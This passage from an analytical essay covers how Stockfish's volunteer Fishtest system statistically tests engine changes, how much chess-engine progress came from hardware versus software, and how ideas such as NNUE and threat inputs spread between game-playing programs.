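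4. A change that passes in fast games (10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move) goes on to games six times as long.
5. If it passes again, the developer asks the maintainers to add it to Stockfish. They can still refuse, for example if it makes the program much more complicated for a small gain.

A faulty or badly configured computer could distort a test, so the server also flags any machine whose results differ too much from the others'.

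### When to stop a test

The first tests had a fixed length of 16,000 fast games and 60,000 slower ones. Fishtest now uses a sequential probability ratio test, which evaluates the results as they arrive and usually needs fewer games.

In the fast test, the server compares the assumption that the change gains nothing with the assumption that it gains two points. It calculates how likely the results so far would be under each, and divides the second probability by the first, so a high ratio favours the change.

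The limits follow from the error rates the developers accept. Suppose the server passes a change when the ratio reaches *A*. Every sequence of results that ends in a pass is then at least *A* times as likely for a change that gains two points as for one that gains nothing. The same holds for all those sequences together, so the server is at least *A* times as likely to pass the first change as the second. The developers want to pass 95 percent of changes that gain two points and only 5 percent of those that gain nothing, so *A* can be at most 0.95/0.05 = 19. By the same argument, the server rejects a change when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

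Programmers use the natural logarithm of the ratio because they can update it by addition as results come in. It starts at 0, and the test ends when it reaches 2.94 (ln 19) or −2.94.

The two points are in normalised Elo, which measures a gain relative to the random variation in game results. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that this keeps the expected length of a test the same whatever the opening book or share of draws.

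### The tests of threat inputs

Threat inputs had to pass at three speeds:

| Test | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Score | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 63,424 | 16,956 | 16,591 | 29,877 | 50.29% | 2.0 |
| Slow | 27,876 | 7,417 | 7,110 | 13,349 | 50.55% | 3.8 |
| Slowest | 12,458 | 3,353 | 3,102 | 6,003 | 51.01% | 7.0 |

In the fast test, the new version scored 16,956 + 29,877/2 = 31,894.5 points out of 63,424, which is 50.29 percent. Under the Elo formula, that is a difference of 400 × log₁₀(0.5029/0.4971), or about two Elo points.

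The standard errors of the three gains are about 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise from the first test to the third. The extra inputs slow the engine, but this matters less when it has more time. All three figures are probably a little high, because a test that stops on success tends to stop during a lucky run.

The server stopped the fast test when the logarithm reached 2.93. For a test with bounds of 0 and 2 points, a good approximation is

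logarithm ≈ (*N*/2) × *u* × (2*t* − *u*)

Here *N* is the number of games, and *t* is the lead over 50 percent divided by the standard deviation of a game's score. The constant *u* is 0.00576, which is two points of normalised Elo in the same units as *t*.

- The lead was 0.00288 and the standard deviation 0.264, so *t* was 0.0109.
- The logarithm was therefore 31,712 × 0.00576 × (0.0218 − 0.00576) = 2.93.
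- With the same score after half as many games, it would have been 1.46, and the test would have continued.

The standard deviation is low because the engines play every opening twice, swapping colours. Stockfish tests start from unbalanced openings, in which the better side often wins both games, giving each engine one win. In this test, 15,797 of the 31,712 pairs ended level. The new version came out ahead in 8,117 and behind in 7,798, a difference of 319 pairs. Counting pairs instead of single games reduced the random variation enough to cut the number of games needed by about half.

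The developers also played 51,144 games to check that the final code was no weaker than the version that had passed. They played another 73,728 on ARM processors, where they measured a gain of 13.9 points. In all, they played about 229,000 games to test one change.

### Thirteen thousand changes

For version 15, released in 2022, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5 percent. Volunteers' computers had played roughly a billion games in the previous year. By November 2026 they had played over 10.3 billion games in total and used 20,900 years of processor time, equal to about 1,500 processor cores running continuously since 2013.

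With so many attempts, some worthless changes will pass by luck. If all 13,000 had been worthless, about 650 would have passed the fast test, and no more than about 33 of those would also have passed the slow one. Luck therefore explains at most a sixth of the 200 changes, if they all went through the ordinary tests. Some did not, because changes that simplify the code are tested only for whether they noticeably weaken the engine. This helps explain why the 200 changes added only 36 Elo points.

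Testing the same idea repeatedly increases the risk that it passes by chance. A worthless idea has a 5 percent chance of passing the fast test on each try, so the chance of at least one pass in five tries is 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). Stockfish's *Fishtest FAQ* therefore sets a general limit of four or five tries.

Fishtest also tunes an engine's numerical settings, as Larry Kaufman did for Rybka 3, but automatically. If a setting is 100, two versions of the engine, one using 96 and the other 104, might play a pair of games, and the setting then moves slightly towards the winner's value. If the version using 104 wins both games, the setting might become 100.4. The procedure can adjust many settings in the same games, but the developers warn in their guide that tuning too many at once produces mostly random changes.

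Some small gains now require very large tests. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records a change worth one or two Elo points that took almost half a million games to test. It went through about 289,000 games without a clear result, then passed two much slower tests of 139,242 and 71,720 games.

The Chessprogramming wiki counted 2,226 testers and 363 developers in July 2024, up from 1,130 and 162 in June 2018. Stockfish's *Governance and responsibilities* lists only three active maintainers for the engine's code and one for Fishtest. But the project no longer depends on its founders. Romstad had largely left by about 2011, and when Costalba stepped down in June 2014, other volunteers took over within days. Shared tests probably made the handover easier, because the new maintainers did not need Costalba's computers or his judgement of which changes worked.

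### The first year

Stockfish is often said to have gained 120 Elo points in Fishtest's first 12 months. That figure comes from CCRL, where Stockfish plays other engines. For *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, the tester Adam Hair instead had 57 versions of Stockfish, from December 2012 to December 2016, each play 100 games against each of the others. He found a gain of about 205 points over the same period, between the versions of 19 March 2013 and 22 March 2014.

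Both figures can be right, since games between versions of one engine exaggerate its progress. The ratio of 120 to 205 is 0.59, close to the 0.60 ratio of the CCRL gain to the project's own figure for Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13.

Hair's list also includes a version from before Fishtest, dated 28 December 2012, which was 32 points weaker than Stockfish 2.3.1, the latest official release at the time. Costalba's team had apparently made the engine worse with some of their changes and not noticed.

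Fishtest may not account for all the later progress. New developers joined at the same time, and their ideas would have helped under any testing system. In the same discussion, Kai Laskos pointed out that Houdini and Komodo, both closed-source, had almost kept pace with Stockfish, and that good testing tools had become available to everyone.

### Are ideas the bottleneck?

Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, was unimpressed when Fishtest appeared. He said on the forum that anyone could buy a couple of cheap servers and run 100,000 games a day, and that the real challenge was "designing and implementing ideas that make a program stronger". Hair agreed in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, writing that testing could separate good ideas from bad ones and tune the numbers, but somebody still had to notice what was missing.

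Steve Maughan asked whether a public record of successful and failed tests might spark new ideas. Linscott replied, more practically, that Fishtest took over the laborious work of running games across many machines. He added that people could now see which ideas had worked and which had not.

Houdart was right about the cost in 2013. His two servers could play 100,000 games a day, so they would have needed only four days to match Fishtest's total at the time. By 2022, volunteers were supplying about 2.7 million games a day, 27 times as many as his servers could play.

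NNUE and threat inputs did not come from Fishtest. But about 98 percent of the changes tested for Stockfish 15 were not worth keeping, so even experienced programmers could not reliably tell good ideas from bad ones without playing the games. The record of failed tests is also useful, because the project asks developers to check it before repeating a test. It is harder to know how often the record has prompted a new idea.

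### Testing for other engines

Weaker engines need much less testing. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* suggests bounds of 0 and 10 points for engines outside the top 200, compared with 0 and 2 for Stockfish's fast test. The number of games needed falls with the square of the gap between the bounds. A change that gains exactly two points takes about 160,000 games on average to pass the narrower test, while one that gains ten takes about 6,400 to pass the wider one. One good computer can play 6,400 fast games in a day or two.

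Developers of small engines can also pool their computers through OpenBench, a testing system that any group can run on its own server. One shared server tests a dozen or more engines, written in languages including Java, C# and Rust. In February 2026 a volunteer connected a 12-core computer to it and gave priority to an engine called Byte-Knight.

Go and shogi programmers shared opponents rather than computers. Go programmers used the CGOS server, where MoGo's rating rose with its new patterns, and shogi programmers used floodgate, which the GPS Shogi team created. Authors connect programs running on their own machines, and the server pairs and rates them. The programs meet unrelated opponents, so the ratings avoid the main problem with self-testing. But the authors' hardware varies, and neither server provides the computing power to test one small change over tens of thousands of games.

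Chess has a similar outside check in TCEC, which Martin Thoresen started in 2010 and the website Chessdom took over in 2014. The organisers supply the hardware and choose the openings. Stockfish has won the latest edition of each main event:

| Event | Runner-up | Runner-up's producer | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season 29, January–April 2026 | Reckless | individual developer | 59–41 |
| Shuffled starting positions, April–May 2026 | Torch | company (Chess.com) | 31½–18½ |
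| Swiss tournament, October–November 2026 | PlentyChess | individual developer | no final match |
| Cup, November 2026 | Lc0 | volunteer project | 12½–11½ |

Volunteer projects have won 21 of the 28 completed seasons, including every season since early 2018. Stockfish won 19 of these and Lc0 won two. Houdini won four seasons and Komodo three, though the organisers later annulled Houdini's last title because of its borrowed code.

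According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish beat Reckless in Season 29, the first final in many seasons that wasn't between Stockfish and Lc0. Stockfish's score corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points, with a margin of error of roughly 50 either way. A TCEC final can show that Stockfish is ahead of an independent rival, but it is much too short to judge individual changes to the program.

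### Do small steps miss large changes?

Stockfish's developers' guide discourages patches that add ten or more lines of code, and calls such a patch a "hippopotamus". Short patches are easier to check and show which idea produced the gain, but the rule also steers volunteers towards adjusting the existing design.

By 2020 the Stockfish project had spent seven years testing and tuning its hand-written evaluation function on Fishtest. NNUE, which came from shogi, then beat that function by 93 points. By the formula above, a version 93 points stronger would pass the fast test after about 1,400 games, so the statistical test had not kept Stockfish from finding such an improvement.

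Shared testing works less well for ideas at an early stage. The first public combination of NNUE and Stockfish was weaker than Stockfish alone, so a project that accepts only immediate gains would have rejected it. People outside the project did the early work, and Fishtest then measured how much it strengthened Stockfish.

Threat inputs also came from other engines, but Stockfish's own volunteers worked on them for months before a version passed testing. So people within the project can pursue a large change if they are willing to go months without a successful test.

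The fast test can also reject a change that is useful only in longer games. Developers normally drop a change that fails it without running the slower test. In February 2026 they doubled the width of one of the network's later layers from 16 to 32. The change failed the fast test, with 49,649 wins and 49,635 losses in 189,184 games, according to the release notes (Stockfish, 2026). They tested it in slower games anyway, where it passed after 37,902 games with a gain of about three Elo points, and the maintainers adopted it.

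## How much of the progress came from faster hardware?

Fishtest plays two versions of Stockfish on the same computer, so the gains it measures come from changes to the software. Over the decades, chess programs have improved through both better software and faster hardware, and programmers have long argued about how much each contributed. In the 2008 forum thread *Hardware vs Software*, one participant suggested testing modern programs on old machines, and expected hardware to account for by far the larger part of the improvement.

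Later estimates of software's share range from about 10 percent to 70 percent. They differ partly because they are based on different data, but mostly because the gain is divided differently between hardware and software.

### Estimates from historical ratings

Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions each program searched. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points, and compute accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings, leaving 12 percent for everything else, including better algorithms. Among 104 Go programs, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 246 more points, but compute accounted for only 49 percent of the variation.

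The regression of chess ratings on compute cannot separate the effect of compute from that of other improvements made at the same time, because compute is its only explanatory variable. The compute that chess programs used grew by about 38 percent a year, or about tenfold every seven years, while programmers kept improving the software. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 120 points, and that better software adds 17 points a year, or about 120 over the same seven years. Ratings would then rise by about 240 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The regression would fit these ratings very closely but attribute all 240 points to hardware, although half came from software.

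Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language with experiments rather than statistics. Engineers have shown many times that a program plays better with more compute. The paper also notes that the Deep Blue team expected 200 points from a tenfold increase, close to its own figure of 242. But if hardware alone had supplied 242 points per tenfold increase, software would have contributed almost nothing in 62 years. Stockfish gained 379 points between versions 3 and 13 on CCRL, which adjusts for differences in hardware. That is about 47 points a year, more than the 37.6 points a year that the programs in the regression gained from all causes.

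The value of extra compute also depends on how much a program already has. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke, who also ran the Stockfish 3 experiment, started Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million positions per move and repeatedly halved the number. The first three halvings lowered its rating by 62 points in total, while the last three, which ended at about 4,300 positions, lowered it by 813. The 242-point figure is therefore an average over very different amounts of compute.

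*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated how many rating points faster hardware was worth and attributed the rest of the gain to software. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades, and the evidence was consistent with around half of that coming from hardware. Grace called the hardware estimates very noisy. In 2008 the SSDF list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace put the 64-bit system at about 30 points and each doubling of the number of processors at 30 to 60. That left between 0 and 30 points for doubling the speed, while people on chess forums usually put it at 60.

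### Replaying old programs

Robert Hyatt ran the 1995 version of Crafty and one from 2010 on the same computer and found the newer one 360 rating points stronger. According to VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, Hyatt also measured a gain of about 80 points each time the speed doubled. Computers had become about 1,000 times faster, or ten doublings, which would add 800 points. Roughly two thirds of the total gain therefore came from hardware and a third from software. Hyatt thought both gains were overestimated but trusted their ratio.

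Crafty was no longer one of the strongest programs by 2010, when Rybka led the rating lists. Hyatt's test therefore misses software progress that other programmers had made.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13, both among the best programs of their time. A good desktop processor ran Stockfish at about 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, roughly eight times as fast. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo points, but it needed about 32 times the compute to play as well as Stockfish 13. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, but expected the result to hold for longer ones.

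Other tests also found large gains from software. Albert Silver's *Komodo 8* (2014) describes a match between that engine on a smartphone and Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 program, on a desktop computer. Komodo won 5–1, although it ran about 50 times slower on the phone than on the desktop. Six games is a very small sample, and the match was published on the website of ChessBase, which sold Komodo. Readers also objected that a 2006 program might make poor use of a 2014 processor. However, a separate test in the forum thread *Some fun with Komodo 8* found that Komodo could match Shredder 6, from 2002, with only about an eightieth as much time.

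An eightyfold saving in 12 years means that software halved the compute needed about every 1.9 years, and Hippke's 32-fold saving in eight years means that it did so about every 1.6 years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that, across many kinds of computing problem, better algorithms are often equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years, so chess software seems to have improved at a fairly ordinary rate.

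Tom Adamczewski's 2022 essay, *The relative importance of hardware and software progress*, compared chess engines at a fixed clock speed. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that he found hardware roughly twice as important as software.

| Source | Comparison | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | ratings of 31 programs against compute | up to 12% |
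| Adamczewski, as Erdil and Besiroglu report | engines at a fixed clock speed | about a third |
| Hyatt, as VandeWettering reports | two versions of Crafty, 15 years apart | about a third |
| Grace | total gain minus an estimate for hardware | about half |
| *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* | two versions of Stockfish, eight years apart | 50–70% |

### One gain divided two ways

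Hippke calculated hardware's share of the progress by dividing 189 points, the gain from faster hardware, by the gap between the two versions of Stockfish. That gap is 379 points on CCRL and 631 in the Stockfish project's own tests, which makes hardware's share 50 or 30 percent, respectively.

This calculation understates software's contribution. CCRL and the Stockfish project both compare versions on equal hardware, so the gap already comes entirely from software, and the gain from faster computers is additional.

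A fuller calculation needs four ratings, one for each version on each computer. Hippke did not measure how much the 2021 computer helped Stockfish 13. Suppose it added 100 points, fewer than for Stockfish 3 because extra speed usually helps less at a higher level, and take 379 as the gap on the 2013 computer. Relative to Stockfish 3 on the 2013 computer, the ratings are:

| | 2013 computer | 2021 computer |
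|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 | 0 | 189 |
| Stockfish 13 | 379 | 479 |

The total gain is 479 points, and there are two ways to get there:

- **Change the computer, then the program.** Hardware adds 189 points and software adds the other 290. Software's share is 61 percent.
- **Change the program, then the computer.** Software adds 379 points and hardware adds the other 100. Software's share is 79 percent.

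Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the new computer helps the old program more than it helps the new program. Erdil and Besiroglu had the same problem in image recognition and used Shapley values, which average the results over every possible order of making the changes. Here, software's average share is 70 percent.

If progress is measured in compute instead of Elo points, software's share changes to 63 percent, because software contributed five of the eight doublings (a factor of 32) and hardware three (a factor of eight). All these estimates of software's share cover eight years in which Stockfish gained both Fishtest and NNUE, so they are probably too high for the history of chess programs as a whole.

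### Whose computer hosts the match

Programmers write software for the computers they have. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, therefore distinguished software that is better on any machine from software that is better only on large ones. He offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches:

1. Run an old engine on a computer from its own time, and find how little compute a modern engine needs to beat it.
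2. Run a modern engine on a modern computer, and find how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

The match on the old computer measures how much better the software has become at playing on the hardware available when the old program was written. The match on the modern computer also includes gains from adapting the software to faster machines, so it usually makes software look more important.

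In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish 8 could search, to imitate slower machines. He estimated that the program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. A year later he matched the speeds to measurements on real old computers and moved the date of the hardware needed to 1997. Ordinary PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software made up for roughly ten years of faster hardware. He gave the program the same amount of memory throughout, although old machines had much less.

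The advantage shrinks on even slower machines, because clever software can do little when the computer can examine only a few positions. On fast machines the advantage can become too large to measure, as it did in the match between Rebel 6 and Stockfish.

Lc0 benefits from being adapted to new hardware, because its neural network makes good use of a modern graphics card. Hippke estimated that on a 1990s Pentium, Lc0 would need about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach the same level. In a study that used the old computer, Lc0 would therefore look like a step backwards.

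Erdil and Besiroglu found that the choice of target matters in the same way. Software appears to contribute little if old programs could reach the target with a few more years of hardware progress, and nearly everything if they could not reach it with any realistic amount of compute. In their work on image recognition, moving from an easy target to a hard one changed the estimated rate of software progress about tenfold.

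An experiment on SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true, avoided some of these difficulties by running new solvers on old hardware and old solvers on new hardware. Solvers from 2019 on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. This suggests that software and hardware contributed about equally over those 20 years, but the experiment used only one set of problems and one time limit.

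### Choosing a move, testing and training

A match on equal hardware equalises only the compute that engines use to choose moves. Developers also use compute to test changes and train evaluation functions, and the results become part of the program.

*Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that faster hardware speeds up software progress by letting researchers run more experiments in the same time. Fishtest is a clear example. Some of Robert Houdart's supporters also donated hardware for testing Houdini, according to an interview that Grace quotes.

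Training can use far more compute than playing. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate its training games but only four to play. KataGo can play on an ordinary processor. One commenter on Christiano's post wrote that on a single core, evaluating one line of play per move, it held a 5-dan rank on an online Go server. He added that older programs could not reach this rank even on large clusters. In an equal-hardware match, all of KataGo's advantage would count as software, although dozens of GPUs had run for weeks to train the program.

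The same applies to the 379 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, some of which came from eight years of Fishtest games and from training an NNUE network. Christiano asked experimenters to leave out knowledge that would have taken more compute than the old engine's developers had available, or at least to measure its effect. None of the estimates above does either, so even if software accounts for a high share of the progress, human ideas may account for less.

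In the 2025 forum thread *The future of computer chess*, Thorsten Czub asked whether the use of graphics cards counted as a software jump or a hardware jump. For Lc0 it is both, because the engine uses a graphics card during games. Stockfish doesn't need a graphics card to play, but it learned from Lc0's data, so the hardware advance helped it before the game, through the weights it learned.

### What the three uses cost a newcomer

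Compute for choosing moves was once a serious barrier, because early programs searched so few positions that every doubling of speed mattered a lot. Thompson and colleagues note that the computers used in chess have become cheaper since 1997. At 17.5 million positions per move, Stockfish 8 gained only 62 rating points from running eight times as fast, so a richer competitor can no longer buy much of an advantage with faster hardware.

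Testing and training an engine now take much more compute than playing games. A newcomer usually doesn't own enough hardware to test many tiny improvements or train a large network from scratch. But with a shared OpenBench server and Lc0's public data, someone writing a small engine needs to buy little beyond a good PC.

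## How fast did ideas spread, and what set the pace?

A newcomer with a good PC and a shared test server still has to hear about a new idea and work out how to implement it. The table gives dates for six ideas from earlier sections. The lag is the time from an idea's first publication until someone else's engine, one of the strongest in its game, was using it.

| Idea | First publication | First strong program | First public code | First leading rival | Lag |
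|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | Crazy Stone, 2006 | Fuego, by 2010 | MoGo, 2007 | about 1 year |
| Bonanza's learning method | 2006 | Bonanza, 2006 | January 2009 | one other top-five program, May 2007 | about 1 year |
| AlphaGo Zero's training, in Go | October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Leela Zero, late 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6½ months |
| AlphaZero's training, in chess | December 2017 | AlphaZero, 2017 | Lc0, early 2018 | Lc0, May 2019 | 17 months |
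| NNUE | spring 2018 | YaneuraOu, May 2019 | chess version, May 2020 | Stockfish, August 2020 | 27 months |
| Threat inputs | Monty's patch, undated | PlentyChess, by November 2025 | Monty's patch | Stockfish, November 2025 | probably over 6 months |

The date for the first rival to use Bonanza's learning method is an inference. Two of the top five programs used the method, developed by Hoki, in 2007. Hoki says in his lecture *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* ("Optimal control of game-tree search") that Bonanza came fourth that year, so the other was a rival. He had released Bonanza for free in June 2005, so other programmers could play against it for almost a year before it won the championship, but they could not see how it had learned.

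The text that Next Chess Move reproduces does not date Monty's patch, so the lag given for threat inputs is a guess based on the half-year of work behind the Stockfish change.

Other reasonable choices of date change the lags a lot. Monte Carlo methods took 14 years to reach MoGo if the count starts from Brügmann's random games of 1993. MCTS took two years if the rival has to be an established program, since Many Faces of Go won in 2008. Hoki's method took three years to reach all the top five shogi programs. Stockfish has never replaced its own search with AlphaZero's. It first benefited from AlphaZero's method in June 2021, 42 months after DeepMind's preprint, by training on Lc0's data.

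### Public code and language

Rivals often reproduced a new method without the inventor's code. MoGo's developers worked from Coulom's paper and his advice, and one of Bonanza's rivals was using Hoki's method two years before he released his code. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, yet Facebook's version was beating professionals within seven months of the paper's publication. A few pages can describe each of these methods, and programmers could find the missing details by experiment.

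Code probably mattered more for NNUE, which is fast only if its inputs, running sums and small-integer arithmetic all fit together. Stockfish merged it on 6 August 2020, 67 days after Henk Drost told chess programmers about Noda's version. By 20 August, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki, the developers of Orion, DON, Igel and several Stockfish derivatives had also tried it, and most reported good results. Almost all of the 27-month lag therefore came before chess programmers were paying attention to NNUE.

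One possible reason for the 27-month delay is that Nasu wrote his paper in Japanese, and the English translation came only after the merge. But shogi programmers, who could read the paper, took a year to win a championship with his design, so the language can explain at most 15 months of the delay. The delay ended when chess programmers learned from Drost's forum post and Noda's instructions that the method was worth trying and how to train a network.

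Writing in English did not guarantee attention either. In early 2009 takodori announced on Chess.com that Bonanza's source code was available, but was "not sure how big this is" to chess programmers. Motohiro Isozaki's advice in 2020 to try inputs for attacked squares also seems to have had no effect.

### The cost of a fair trial

AlphaGo Zero's method was by far the most expensive of the six to try, but it had the shortest lag because Facebook was willing to pay for 2,000 GPUs. Lc0's volunteers needed 17 months to succeed with nearly the same method in chess. Money explains only part of that difference, because Lc0 also faced a harder test. It had to beat Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human, while Facebook's evidence came from games against professionals and against Leela Zero, which was still in training.

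The computing power needed for training explains little of the delay with NNUE, since anyone with a good PC could train a network. Nasu's network has fewer weights than a Bonanza-style evaluation function, and according to the Chessprogramming Wiki, developers consider the training needed to be roughly proportional to the number of weights.

Developers need meaningful test results as well as computing power. Before the 2006 shogi championship, Grimbergen and Jeff Rollason exchanged their programs, Spear and Shotest. Spear won most of the games on Grimbergen's computers, and Shotest won most of the games on Rollason's. Grimbergen concluded that the programs were probably about equally strong, so someone who had run only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

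Threat inputs were harder to test fairly. According to Pohl, the idea was good, but it slowed Stockfish so much that early versions did worse in fast games. In January 2026, the developer of Theoria, an engine made from Stockfish 16.1 with a new network, reported in the forum thread *Threat inputs and engine eval stability* that threat inputs had not made the engine stronger and had made its scores less stable. Chris Bao, who wrote the threat input change for Stockfish, suspected a mistake in the code. He pointed out that a sequential test shows whether a change is good enough, but not whether the code implements it correctly.

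A failed test of threat inputs is informative only after months of optimisation and with a large network. Developers who give up after the first bad result are acting sensibly, but this slows the spread of the idea.

### Shared code bases

Shared code saved work for Noda with NNUE and for Gary Linscott with Lc0, but only after each had decided to try the idea. The shogi program YaneuraOu had a search compatible with Stockfish's from the start, but that did not prompt chess programmers to look at shogi programs.

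Threat inputs spread between engines with less in common. *Yukari*'s project page lists its code as 99.5 percent Rust, while Stockfish is written in C++, so neither team could simply paste in the other's code. But they could read it, and both were building the same general kind of network.

NNUE most plausibly spread late because it took a long time for somebody to tell the right people, and then very quickly because the code was public, training took little compute, and engines' existing search already suited it. The other five cases do not fit this account especially well. MCTS spread without shared code, and threat inputs reached Stockfish slowly even though everything was public.

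### What six cases cannot show

The six ideas in the table were chosen because they succeeded. The table leaves out ideas that nobody took up and ideas that rivals tried and rightly dropped. Other successful ideas would have given a different picture. For example, Deep Blue still did not use null-move pruning in 1997.

Six cases are also too few to separate the explanations. Treating public code, language, cost and a shared code base as yes-or-no factors gives 16 combinations, and the cases can cover at most six. Public code and a shared code base also tend to occur together. Nobody can test whether the ideas in Nasu's 2018 paper would have spread faster if it had been in English.

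### An experiment on early disclosure

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a controlled comparison outside game programming, reported in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that identified the gene segments making up 100,000 genetic sequences as quickly and accurately as possible.

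They sorted the members by skill, using TopCoder's Elo-based ratings, and randomly divided each set of three similar members among three groups. The contest lasted two weeks:

- In the **closed** group, members could see everyone's scores but not their programs.
- In the **open** group, every program became visible to the whole group, source code included, as soon as its author submitted it.
- In the **mixed** group, the first week was closed and the second was open.

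Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. In the closed group, all of it went to the five best programs. In the open group, half went to the five best and half to people whose earlier programs the winners said they had drawn on.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
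| Score that the top tenth reached | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group produced the best program with less than a third as many submissions as the closed group. Thirty of its 33 active members looked at other people's programs, about 34 each on average. Most of the open group's scores rose together, close behind the current leader's, while the closed group's scores rose and fell independently. The open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's, so sharing mainly helped those near the top.

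The open group also had 28 percent fewer active members and tried 30 percent fewer approaches. Its active members reported working 10 hours on average, against 14 in the closed group, though only 60 percent answered that question. Three specialists recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used, and each combination counted as a separate approach. By the researchers' measure, the open group's submissions were about as concentrated as if they had been spread evenly across seven approaches, compared with ten in the closed group.

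Boudreau and Lakhani concluded that early disclosure makes reuse easier but weakens the incentive to take part and draws people towards approaches that already work. They could not rule out that lower effort caused some of the loss of variety, since a group that submits 99 programs will usually try fewer things than one that submits 319.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one group of each kind. If one member of the open group happened to submit an excellent program early, everyone else could copy it, and a second open group might have gone quite differently. The mixed group fell between the other two on entrants, submissions, approaches and best score, which makes a fluke less likely but is no substitute for repeating the experiment. Another problem is that the open group's top prize was $250 a week instead of $500, so some people may have stayed away because of the money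 rather than the sharing.

The researchers warned against concluding that open contests always produce better programs. Two weeks is also short compared with the decades of engine development, and leaves little time for a neglected approach to overtake the popular one.

Still, both regimes are recognisable in computer chess. On Fishtest, changes are public while their authors are still testing them, as in the open group. Commercial developers released their engines, and DeepMind its papers, only when the work was finished, and the commercial developers kept their source code private even then. The mixed group is the interesting one for contest designers, because it tried nearly as many approaches as the closed group and still had a better top score and by far the best median.

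### Why people give their work away

Ned Gulley of the software company MathWorks and Karim Lakhani studied programming contests in which entrants could borrow each other's code. According to a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, both new code and reused code made an entry more likely to take the lead, and reuse had twice as large an effect. Strong engines have developed in a similar way, with authors borrowing much of the structure and adding a little of their own. Complicated entries did worse, which fits Stockfish's preference for short patches.

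To explain why people contribute to such systems, the MIT economist Eric von Hippel argued that users often invent things because they need them, before any manufacturer does, and that many then share the result freely. Two older theories don't explain this well. In the private-investment model, innovators spend money because they can keep the returns, for example through a patent. In the collective-action model, people contribute to something everyone can use, and each is tempted to let the others do the work.

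*Incentives for Developers' Contributions and Product Performance Metrics in Open Source Development*, based on a survey of 160 open-source developers, also starts from the failure of both models to explain open source. Von Hippel and Georg von Krogh argue that contributors get private benefits that mere users do not, such as learning, enjoyment and a program adapted to their needs. Levine and Prietula (2014), in *Open Collaboration for Innovation*, cite von Hippel's work with Carliss Baldwin for the observation that similar patterns now exist beyond software.

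Much of this fits David Wu, who wanted a strong Go program for himself. It fits Hoki only partly, because he knew little about shogi and hardly needed a better opponent. He says in his lecture that he decided to write a shogi program after reading about computer chess in the summer of 2004. Early the next year he applied what he knew from his job controlling chemical reactions to learning evaluation functions.

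The theory does not cover people such as Yoji Ojima, who kept their work secret and sold it, or DeepMind, which had no particular use for a chess engine. It also does not predict how quickly rivals pick up what somebody has shared.

### Copying and variety

The Computer Shogi Association's library rule openly encouraged copying, and the association's measures to protect variety had a limited effect. In 2019, according to the wiki page on YaneuraOu, 16 programs listed YaneuraOu among their libraries, including the runner-up and the third-placed program.

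Games between shogi programs became less varied in at least one respect. *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, a study of how shogi programs have influenced professionals' choice of openings, reports that the use of ranging-rook openings fell steeply in games between programs but not markedly in games between professionals. In these openings, a player moves the rook across to the other side of the board early on. Shared libraries may have contributed to the fall, but programs would also drop the openings if they are weaker at the programs' level, and the study's figures cannot distinguish these explanations.

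Chess engines have converged too, because their developers share training tools and data. A new engine may add little, as Theoria did. Its critics in the forum thread objected that a new network did not turn Stockfish 16.1 into a different engine.

In *Searching for more info on Monty* (Manev, 2026), a chess fan complains that most developers have gone wrong by copying Stockfish, which has led to strong but boring play. He much prefers Monty. That is a matter of taste, and Stockfish's developers aim for strength, not entertainment. Monty is also strong. Ed Schröder reported in the same thread that it won 9,565 of 15,000 fast games, or 64 percent, against a pool of engines rated around 3400.

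Stockfish has kept improving despite convergence, but two of its biggest recent changes came from people working on something different. NNUE came from shogi, and threat inputs came from a chess engine with another kind of search. Computer chess as a whole therefore differs from the open group in the experiment, whose members all saw the same programs from the first day. The distance between chess and shogi programmers delayed NNUE's arrival in chess by two years, but it also kept a different line of work going long enough to produce NNUE.

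## Can this history predict who will lead in AI?

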